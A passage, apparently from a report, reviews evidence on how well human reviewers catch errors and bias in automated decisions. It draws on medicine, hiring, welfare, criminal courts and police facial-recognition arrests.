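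The inexperienced readers corrected a fifth of the wrong suggestions and changed a fifth of the right ones to wrong ones, so they were very poor at telling the two apart. The scale has several categories, so some readers may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong rating. Users would probably soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong 12 times in 40, but the experiment was too short to show that.

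AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health-care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely fails, and then miss the few failures that occur. The recruiter in the example reads about 23 files per working day. If 10% of the rejections are wrong, the recruiter sees two or three mistakes a day. If only 1% are wrong, the recruiter sees one every four or five days, after about a hundred files in which careful reading made no difference.

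Checking also takes time. De-Arteaga and colleagues survey earlier research that links over-reliance to complex tasks and time pressure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check independently. A recruiter with thirty seconds can compare the dates on a CV with the dates the system recorded, but cannot find out whether a foreign qualification is equivalent to a local one. Under time pressure, a mistake about equivalence is therefore much more likely to get through than a wrong date.

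Anchoring is the tendency to favour the first answer a person sees. A recruiter who sees the label "low fit" before opening a CV may look for reasons to agree with it, and can find some in nearly every CV. More reading does not necessarily help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave people long answers written by the language model GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. After checking, the participants were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

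Finally, disagreeing with the system is personally riskier for reviewers than agreeing with it. A recruiter who overrides a rejection and brings in someone who then does badly may have to explain why they ignored the score, whereas one who confirms a wrong rejection will probably never hear about it, because the applicant goes elsewhere. Reducing accountability would not necessarily help, since De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite an experiment in which accountability to others reduced automation bias. It may matter whether reviewers have to justify all their decisions or only their disagreements.

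Instead of over-relying on a system, some people ignore it after seeing it make a mistake, even when it is more accurate than they are. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it raises the false-change rate rather than lowering the catch rate.

### Doctors with a wrong diagnosis on the screen

Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn knee ligament in 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, 14 days apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis on the screen and once without, in random order. Their average accuracy rose from 87.2% without the system to 96.4% with it.

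In 132 of the 8,000 assisted readings, a clinician who had been right without the system gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing the system's wrong one. These errors made up almost half of the 290 mistakes that remained. The clinicians had heard beforehand that low-confidence diagnoses were unreliable, yet those diagnoses misled them more often than the others did. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the system had misled them.

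The published breakdown of the readings gives enough detail to calculate both rates. The system was wrong in about 9% of readings. The clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in about 67% of those, and they went wrong in fewer than 1% of the readings where the system was right. By the formula above, these rates are easily good enough for review to reduce errors. But without the system, the same clinicians had diagnosed about 77% of those difficult scans correctly, so seeing a wrong diagnosis lowered their accuracy on them by about ten percentage points.

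The system misled the average sports-medicine expert 1.6 times in 200 scans, compared with 4.5 times for the average doctor without that training. The non-specialists also gained by far the most from the system's correct diagnoses, so an employer or hospital that barred them from using it would cause more errors than it prevented. These results come from a test in which clinicians looked for only one injury and spent an average of 9 to 14 seconds on each scan.

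Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem either. In a randomised trial from 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Their average includes the three cases with sound advice, so if the whole drop came from the three with planted errors, they scored about 28 points lower on those cases on average.

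Other medical studies had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone. *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports on an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a deliberately biased system cut clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%. An explanation of the system's reasoning raised this to 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The researchers concluded that clinicians may not be able to act as a failsafe against a flawed system.

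### Reviewing text and code from language models

Language models produce paragraphs of fluent argument rather than a short scan or score, and a reviewer may not know the subject. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people online for their first study and gave them hard questions with two possible answers. GPT-4 got 75% of them right, but the participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They gave their own estimate, talked to the model, and estimated again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers. Reading these arguments helped on questions where the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage.

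Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues with more encouraging results, in which people working with a language model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Recchia and colleagues suspect that the successful participants simply answered when they already knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations, so the extra messages may not have caused the wrong answers. But if the strategy explains the result, the participants caught errors by knowing things the model didn't, and there are fewer such things as models improve. The models in these two experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable.

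A recruiter has a slightly better chance of catching the system's mistakes, because a recruiter can know things that are not in the system, for example that a local factory's closure in March explains the gap in forty applicants' CVs.

Programmers who supervise AI agents face a similar task. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people who oversaw a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which cause no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while the share of defects they found varied substantially.

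A recruiter may open the file, spend five minutes on it and sincerely report having reviewed it without comparing the dates on the CV with those in the system. Colorado's requirement to consider primary evidence would put the CV in front of the recruiter, but no rule about time or access can ensure that they compare the dates.

### Do a person and a system together beat either alone?

A person and a system working together perform significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone, although people who defend human review often assume otherwise. This finding comes from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. The losses came in tasks where people made decisions, while tasks where they created content showed gains.

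People and the system together usually did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the system alone when the system was better, presumably because people changed too many correct outputs. Studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that fits the second pattern. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors, half of them using a language model, each worked on up to six written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors with the model barely benefited from it, even though it was better at diagnosis than they were, so excessive trust was not their main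 problem.

In the knee experiment, by contrast, the system alone was right in about 91% of readings, the clinicians alone in 87%, and the two together in 96%. One likely reason is that the system and the clinicians made different mistakes, and a doctor who looked at the scan could often see an error. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on such tools and found mixed results, often without a clear explanation.

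Gaube and colleagues, who proposed the definition of oversight used earlier, separate two aims that people in this debate tend to conflate. The first is error detection, in which the overseer notices inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. The second, more demanding aim is synergy, in which the person and the system together outperform either alone. Reviewers in an experiment can catch many errors and still fail to achieve synergy because their own mistaken changes cancel out the gain. The catch rate is what matters for an applicant whom the system wrongly rejected, but overall performance also matters for the employer and the other applicants.

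### Which of these tasks resemble decisions about rights?

Most of the experiments come from medicine, where people judge conditions that already exist, such as whether a ligament is torn. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish these diagnostic tasks, where a person could in principle know the answer, from prognostic tasks, which concern what someone will do in the future. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks and algorithm aversion in prognostic ones.

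Decisions about rights include both diagnoses and forecasts. Checking whether two photographs show the same person, or whether an income record belongs to a claimant or to someone else with the same name, is a diagnostic task, and the medical results probably carry over to it reasonably well. Predicting whether an applicant will do the job well, a borrower will repay or a prisoner will reoffend is forecasting. A reviewer can check the facts that went into a forecast but has nothing to check the forecast itself against, and people generally forecast less accurately than statistical models do. Employers also never find out how rejected applicants would have performed, so reviewers get no feedback to learn from.

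Much of a reviewer's work therefore involves both mistakes that are easier to catch and mistakes that are harder to catch. In the hiring example, a good recruiter could catch the misread employment dates but would have much more trouble noticing that a system gave correct dates too much weight.

There is little direct evidence from hiring. *Check the box!* examined AI tools that preselect job applicants and found no earlier study of automation bias among the people who use such tools to make decisions. In its experiment, how thoroughly people verified the system's output affected the quality of their decisions. This supports the common-sense view that a recruiter has to open the applicant's file, but it doesn't show how often reviewers in a busy personnel department catch the system's mistakes.

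The experiments also differ from real work in ways that could raise or lower the catch rate. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the research for relying mostly on artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. Participants know that errors are likely and that someone is watching, which should raise the catch rate. But they may care less because their decisions don't affect a real patient or applicant.

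At least one trial in ordinary practice found no sign of automation bias. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and the doctors' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The doctors evidently did not copy the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, nobody planted errors in the assessments, so the trial can't show how many the doctors would have caught. Similar notes could also mean the assessments mostly matched what the doctors already thought.

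### Override rates in Poland and Spain

Public agencies have produced a different kind of figure, showing how often their staff changed a system's output. The rates are strikingly low, and the systems affected very large numbers of people.

In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, using a score that a computer calculated from personal data and a short interview. The profile determined what help a person could get. Staff could change it, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital-rights group in Warsaw. Their reported reasons for not changing it included lack of time, fear of their supervisors' reaction and a belief that the score was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme in 2018 because the government had set its rules by ministerial regulation when they should have been set by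 statute. The ruling did not depend on whether the profiles were accurate or whether staff had reviewed them properly. The government abolished the scheme in 2019.

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, whether a prisoner will reoffend. Its results can influence parole decisions. In 2021 the newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported that officials departed from the tool's result in 3.2% of cases. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, published an outside audit in 2024 that questioned the tool's reliability.

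Spain's Interior Ministry runs VioGén, which scores the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence. The score helps determine how much police protection she gets. A 2022 Eticas audit found that officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the score but not lower it, so the 95% includes any cases in which an officer thought the score was too high. The ministry introduced a new version of the system in January 2025.

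### 1.2 seconds at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna is a more extreme case, though the reported figures measure review time rather than override rates. ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that the company's doctors had denied more than 300,000 payment claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. The company's software checked each claim's diagnosis and its test or treatment against a list and passed mismatches to a doctor, who could sign off denials in batches.

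Cigna said that the software only matched codes and was not AI, that it covered inexpensive and routine procedures, and that the review came after patients had been treated. Cigna may well have answered the charge that a machine denied people care, but not the charge about review, because nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Patients sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to go ahead.

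Time per case is more informative here than an override rate because it rules out the possibility that a doctor considered each file and agreed with the software. It doesn't prove that the denials were wrong, since software can apply a simple coverage rule correctly 300,000 times without human review.

### What a low override rate can mean

The Polish figure is consistent with staff rubber-stamping the computer's choices, and the reported lack of time supports that reading. But the figure alone doesn't prove it, because an override rate doesn't show how many mistakes the system made. Suppose the recruiter in the example had overridden just 1% of the 6,000 rejections, or 60. If the system had made only 60 mistakes, the recruiter could have caught them all. If it had made 600, the recruiter would have missed at least 540.

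A low override rate does not show that an agency's system is accurate. Staff who never look at the files will rarely disagree with the output, however bad it is. A rule that allows changes in only one direction, as with VioGén, can also lower the rate. Staff who dislike a score may re-enter the answers until it changes, and override statistics would not include those changes.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that frequent corrections do not necessarily mean good oversight either, and that qualitative review of individual cases should accompany correction rates. In the table above, the person who picked files at random had the same override rate as the excellent reviewer.

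A change in the override rate can sometimes be more informative than its level. If a software update doubles the system's errors and the override rate stays flat, reviewers are probably not catching the new errors. But someone has to know that errors doubled to draw that conclusion, and agencies seldom know this at the time, though one county in Pennsylvania found out by accident.

### The fault in Allegheny County

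In Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, workers on a telephone hotline for suspected child abuse and neglect decide whether the county should investigate each report. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records to produce a score from 1 to 20. The score reflects how likely it is that someone will report the child again, or that the authorities will remove the child from home. If the removal score was 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigation.

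The county later discovered that the database sometimes returned zeros instead of records when the tool looked up a family's history. As a result, workers saw some scores that were too low or, less often, too high, though most of these were only slightly off. The fault let De-Arteaga and colleagues study how workers responded to wrong scores in real child-abuse cases, where no ethics board would have let researchers plant errors. They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what workers had seen and done.

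The workers took the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated more of the families with the highest correct scores and fewer of the rest. But they also used their own judgment. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because the county later offered services to more than half of the investigated families in that range whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others they investigated.

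For scores that were too high, the result is less clear. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases that carried a mandatory flag and 57% of those where the fault had produced the flag. So they departed from 43% of the wrong flags and 34% of flags overall. That is a real difference in the right direction, but a modest one. (A departure from a correct flag was not necessarily a mistake, since the score was only one thing that workers had to consider.)

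The same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalysed the data with more careful statistics in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2022). They counted only 41 wrongly flagged cases among nearly 11,000 referrals. This time they compared the wrongly flagged families with similar families who had no flag. The wrongly flagged families were more likely to be investigated, and those investigations were less likely to lead to services, but neither result was significant at the strict threshold the researchers had chosen. Both analyses can be right. Workers noticed that something was wrong with the wrongly flagged cases, but the flag, with its requirement for a supervisor's approval, may still have led to some unnecessary investigations.

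A larger difficulty is that the fault depended partly on the family's characteristics, so a family whose score was too low may have been at higher risk in ways that even the corrected score missed. Workers might then have investigated because of something the caller said, without noticing any error in the score. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the data can still rule out the possibility that workers blindly followed the displayed score, since they would then have treated all cases with the same score alike.

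The workers had advantages that many reviewers lack. They heard the caller's account and could open the county's records, where the missing history was still visible. Many had done the job before the tool existed and knew how to read those records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions helped, but they could not test each one separately. The error was also easy to catch, because it was a factual omission that anyone looking at the right screen could spot.

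### Two changed decisions in Douglas County

Child-welfare teams in Douglas County, Colorado, deferred even less to risk scores. The county randomly gave some teams access to a new score, also from 1 to 20. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. They found only two instances of workers changing a decision because the score was high.

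The workers did not object to the score in principle, but they mostly disregarded it unless it was very high or very low. When it conflicted with their own view, they explained the conflict away, often by saying that the tool gave too much weight to old records or did not account for the family's circumstances. The transcripts can't show whether this was sound judgment or algorithm aversion. If the Allegheny fault had occurred there, it would probably have affected very few decisions, but a correct warning about a child in danger might have had just as little effect.

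In both counties, workers formed an opinion of the case from the original report and treated the score as one more piece of information. The recruiter who receives a list of 6,000 names marked for rejection starts with the system's answer, and may have no opinion of any applicant to compare it with.

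## Do human overrides reduce discrimination or add to it?

Field studies have found that human overrides narrow gaps between groups in some settings and widen them in others. Recruiters at a Danish job portal and call screeners in Pennsylvania produced smaller gaps than their systems would have alone. Judges in Kentucky widened a racial gap by overriding a lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants. A recruiter can also widen the gap between two groups of applicants while correcting hundreds of wrong rejections.

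### The same number of corrections, opposite effects

In the hiring example, the system advances 44% of group A and 30% of group B, an adverse-impact ratio of 0.68. Suppose that each group has 300 of the 600 wrong rejections and, for simplicity, that recruiters never reverse a correct rejection.

| Recruiter | Overrides in group A | Overrides in group B | Group A advanced | Group B advanced | Adverse-impact ratio |
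|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews | 0 | 0 | 44.3% | 30.0% | 0.68 |
| Even-handed | 120 | 120 | 46.0% | 34.0% | 0.74 |
| Kinder to group A | 210 | 30 | 47.3% | 31.0% | 0.66 |
| Catches everything | 300 | 300 | 48.6% | 40.0% | 0.82 |

The even-handed recruiter and the one who is more lenient toward group A both correct 240 mistakes and have an override rate of 4%, but the first narrows the gap and the second widens it. The second recruiter could do this without disliking anyone, for example by giving applicants with a career break the benefit of the doubt when their previous employers are familiar, if group A applicants are more likely to have worked for those employers.

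Neither recruiter could notice this from the files, because each reviews 23 a day and only about one applicant from each group among them was wrongly rejected. A recruiter could also close the gap by advancing unqualified applicants from group B, which would improve the ratio but add errors.

A biased system can affect its users' judgment even after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) gave volunteers a made-up diagnostic task, some with help from a supposed AI that made one systematic error. The volunteers who had this help made the same error and kept making it when they later worked without help. If recruiters learn the same way, some of a biased tool's bias may remain in their decisions after their employer withdraws the tool.

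Recruiters who know their tool's bias might try to compensate for it, but the bias can change. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of résumés with names that suggested different races, using 24,024 paired job postings for each model. The direction of the racial bias reversed between older and newer models. A recruiter who kept compensating for the old model's bias after switching to a new one would therefore add to the new model's bias.

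### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct a system that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported the results in 2024 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

The researchers first recruited more than 500 people in Italy and Germany as real applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job. They also played a lending game in which each person received 100 tokens, invested them to get 300, and chose how many to give back to the lender. The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would perform well. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score, and they favoured men strongly and Germans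 less strongly. The "fair" systems left out gender and nationality and were less accurate (about 85%, compared with 91% for the generic hiring system).

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in the two countries each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair system and a third from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers told the professionals who had the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

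That warning made no measurable difference. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Those who decided alone had favoured women over similar men. Fair advice removed that preference, and generic advice turned it into discrimination against women. The generic advice also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair advice did not remove the nationality bias.

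The professionals did this without trusting the systems much. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, so their behavior was closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. But a weak influence in the same direction on every decision is enough to create a gap between groups. An employer therefore can't conclude that recruiters are resisting a system's bias just because they often disagree with it.

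The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices. Before choosing, they had stated which kinds of applicant they favoured, and both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. These preferences had about the same effect whether the professionals received fair advice, generic advice or none. Although the fair system added no bias of its own, it did not reduce theirs.

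The researchers interviewed 13 of the professionals afterwards. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and showed little willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own view of fairness, they put the company first. They thought they were better than the system at judging an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities. They complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Thirteen volunteers is a small sample, but their answers are relevant to the legal tests that ask whether a reviewer has *authority* to disagree, because someone can have that authority and see no reason to use it against the firm's habits.

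Picking someone good at sums for a few euros is very different from making a real appointment. The fair systems also kept age and income, which can stand in for gender or nationality. Even so, the professionals had a clearer warning about their system's bias than most recruiters will get. The Centre's summary, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. This is awkward for the Commission, which proposed the AI Act and its oversight duty.

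### Breaking ties the system's way

American participants followed biased AI advice far more closely in a later experiment. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) asked 528 people recruited online to choose three of five résumés for interview, with four minutes for each set. Two résumés belonged to white men and two to equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth applicant was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships of student or heritage groups signalled race. The AI recommendations were simulated, but the researchers based the moderate level of bias on measurements of how real language models ranked such résumés.

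Without advice, participants favoured neither group. For well-paid jobs, 90% of their selections had a white majority when the system recommended only white applicants, compared with 9% when it recommended only the other applicants. When the system was moderately biased, it favoured white applicants for those jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Hiring experience made no detectable difference. Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor often moved towards them.

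The study's design may make these numbers larger than they would be in a real office. Participants had to choose three of four equally good applicants, so some imbalance was unavoidable, and anyone who accepted both recommended applicants had already given one group a majority. It was also reasonable to use the recommendation to break the tie. But if every recruiter breaks every tie that way, the employer reproduces the system's bias exactly. A catch rate would not reveal this bias, because no single choice was a mistake.

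That may also explain part of the contrast with the European professionals, who could see differences in education, income and interview score and had strong views about them. People seem to follow a system most when they have the least basis for their own judgment. After recruiters discard the clearly unqualified applicants, those who remain are often hard to tell apart.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. They were then up to 13% more likely to choose applicants who went against the stereotype. This result is promising but needs further testing, because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. In an article for Brookings, the researchers argue that rules calling for a human in the loop are not enough, because people cannot adequately identify the bias that enters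 their own decisions.

### Recruiters who narrowed the gap

Field data from Denmark are more encouraging. Recruiters at Jobindex, the country's largest job portal, search a CV database and contact suitable people about vacancies. Since 2023, a recommendation system has first shown them a list of 100 candidates, which they may use or ignore. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each month, they divided the share of women's CVs that recruiters contacted by the share of men's, so 1 means equal treatment.

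| How candidates were chosen | Average ratio, women to men |
|---|---|
| The system's top recommendations, with no human choice | 0.70 |
| Recruiters choosing from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list and searched for themselves | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

Women did better at each stage where recruiters looked more closely, making up a larger share of the people contacted than of the people whose details recruiters had only clicked on. The last row combines the candidates recruiters took from the list with those they then found themselves. The candidates from that later search alone had a ratio of 0.88.

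Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the list, partly based on how hard the vacancy looked and which industry it was in, so the differences between recruiters' results may reflect the vacancies. The comparison with the system is more reliable because the system made recommendations for every vacancy. The ratio also compares women and men across the whole database, regardless of whether they were qualified for a particular job. Jobindex does not know whom employers hired.

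Two features of the recruiters' work probably helped. Search results hid candidates' names, photographs, ages and genders, so recruiters had little chance to favour men deliberately. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the system may have learned its bias from earlier years, when recruiters could see names and photographs. Recruiters also contacted about 23 people per vacancy and could look beyond the list, so they could add a woman without dropping a man, which is often impossible when an employer has one job to offer.

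The recruiters reduced the system's bias but did not remove it. Men were still overrepresented in about 85% of job categories, including childcare, where most of the CVs belonged to women.

### Judges and risk scores

Much of the older evidence comes from American criminal courts, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Many courts give judges a score that estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, but judges are free to disagree with it.

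In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Green and Chen asked online workers to estimate these risks from short profiles of defendants. Workers who saw a risk score made more accurate estimates than those who did not, but still did worse than the score alone. The score also tended to raise their estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for white defendants. Green and Chen called these responses "disparate interactions" because the racial gap arose from how people used the score, not only from the score itself.

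Their larger follow-up, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), had 2,140 participants make decisions as well as predictions. The score made participants more sensitive to risk when deciding whom to detain, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. The effect is small, and none of the participants was a judge. But the study shows that better predictions do not necessarily lead to fairer decisions, because a score can also change how much weight people give to the risk it predicts.

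A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges had to give a reason for requiring money bail in these cases. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. After accounting for differences in regional trends, Stevenson found that the law had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

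*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same score. Part of the gap arose because judges in whiter counties followed the new default more often. But the same judge was also more likely to override it for a moderate-risk Black defendant than for a comparable white one in the same period.

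In the two Kentucky studies, Stevenson counted who stayed in jail, and Albright looked at the first bail decision. A defendant with money bail may still pay it and go home, so a gap in bail need not lead to an equal gap in detention. Albright's result is more worrying for anyone relying on overrides as a safeguard, because the judge treated two defendants with the same score differently.

Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests why judges respond to a default. A lenient recommendation made judges considerably more lenient in borderline cases, apparently because it protected them from blame if a released defendant committed a crime. If so, a judge who overrides a lenient recommendation gives up that protection to be stricter, and Kentucky's judges were more willing to do so when the defendant was Black.

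Randomised trials are rare in this field, but Dane County, Wisconsin, ran one in which the judge received a risk score in randomly chosen cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 cases in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*. The score had little effect on decisions overall or on existing racial differences. It appeared to make decisions stricter for men rated as risky and more lenient for women, so it may have widened a gender gap.

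A second analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues (2024), compared the judge's decisions with those based on the score alone. The judge's decisions were generally better, whether or not the judge saw the score. Following the score automatically would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones. So the judge seems to have protected some non-white defendants from the score's mistakes. Showing the judge the score had little benefit for anyone.

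Dane County is one place with its own judges and risk score, so its results can't overturn those from Kentucky. Stevenson and Doleac found a different pattern in Virginia, where judges used risk scores in sentencing. Judges systematically gave young defendants more lenient sentences than their scores suggested, because they saw youth as a reason for mercy, while youth raised the defendants' risk scores. Strictly following the scores would have removed that leniency. Whether the leniency was right depends on the purpose of a sentence, which a risk score can't determine.

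### The hotline in Allegheny County

The best-known evidence in favour of overrides comes from Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline, whose workers see a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) draws on four years of decisions and interviews with the workers. The investigation rate was 9 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with the 20 points it would have been if decisions had followed the score alone.

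The workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what the score left out. A family that has used public services for years has a long record, which can raise its score regardless of what the caller reported. A worker who knows the complaint is about a missed dental appointment can discount that record.

The county later sent the researchers corrected data. They ran the whole analysis again and the main result held.

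A more serious objection is that the 20-point gap comes from a simulation, because the county never let the score decide alone. The size of the gap depends on the cut-off above which the simulated system would investigate. Another is that even a perfect simulation would not show that the workers made the county fairer than it was before the tool arrived. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan compared the county before and after it introduced the tool and reported that racial disparities narrowed. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped to design the tool.) Both results can be true if workers using the score produced smaller disparities than either the score or the workers alone.

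A smaller gap is an improvement if workers narrowed it by sparing Black families pointless investigations, but not if they did so by leaving Black children in danger. The usual outcome measures cannot fully distinguish between these possibilities, because later reports and removals also depend on neighbours, teachers, caseworkers and judges who may be biased themselves. The workers' explanations for disagreeing with the score make it more plausible that they spared families pointless investigations, but those explanations are self-reported.

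### Arrests after a face match

American police forces commonly tell officers that a facial-recognition match is only a lead and that they need other evidence before an arrest. Officers have repeatedly failed to follow this human-oversight rule.

Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), list 14 people whom US police wrongfully arrested after false matches between February 2019 and August 2025. In September 2026, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reported another case, that of a 38-year-old man in Jacksonville, Florida, whom it calls Nick. That makes at least 15 publicly known cases. The true number is probably higher, because police often do not disclose that they used the technology.

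Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had emailed a picture of the suspect to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial-recognition software and sent back Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that software had produced the match, but told police in the next two counties only that the suspect had been "recognized". Detectives compared the photographs, thought the women looked alike and did not check whether Williams had been in Maryland.

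Several people therefore reviewed the match without testing it. The software is designed to find faces that resemble the suspect's, so a detective who confirms a resemblance learns almost nothing new. Detectives in the second and third counties did not even know that the match came from software.

A witness can fail as a check for the same reason. In at least seven of the cases, police put the matched person's photograph into a line-up. The witness then saw one face that software had picked for its likeness to the culprit, alongside others that had not been picked that way. An identification made under those conditions looks like independent evidence but largely repeats the software's result.

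Officers also ignored evidence that plainly contradicted a match. Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect was not visibly pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man New York police were looking for. In Reno, Nevada, an officer arrested Jason Killinger after a match. According to the complaint in Killinger's lawsuit, quoted by Biometric Update, the officer later testified that such an arrest required corroboration and that there had been none.

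A facial recognition similarity score measures only how alike two images are, but people may misread it as the chance that a suspect is guilty. If the culprit's photograph is not in the database, even the highest-scoring candidate is innocent. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that software gave a score of 93% for Robert Dillon, a Florida man. He had never been to the city where the crime took place, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

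Judges who sign arrest warrants can act as a further check only on what police tell them. In Louisiana, the applications for warrants to arrest Randal Quran Reid cited "a credible source" and did not mention facial recognition. Reid sued, alleging that the sheriff's office had no policy or training for the technology, and the case settled for $200,000, Biometric Update reports.

Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black, though several recent cases involve white people. Yu and Wessler cite studies in which the technology produced more false matches for people of colour, women, and the youngest and oldest adults. The fifteen known cases are too few, and came to light too haphazardly, to show how much of the racial pattern comes from the software and how much from police. But an officer who accepts every match passes on any difference between groups in the software's rate of false matches.

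Under a settlement with Robert Williams, another man on the list, Detroit police may no longer seek a warrant based only on a facial-recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has put a similar rule into state law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police from using facial recognition. Detroit's rule is better than a general instruction to corroborate because it specifies the false corroboration that had led to wrongful arrests. But it applies only in Detroit, and *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes officers who still treated a list of possible matches as probable cause.

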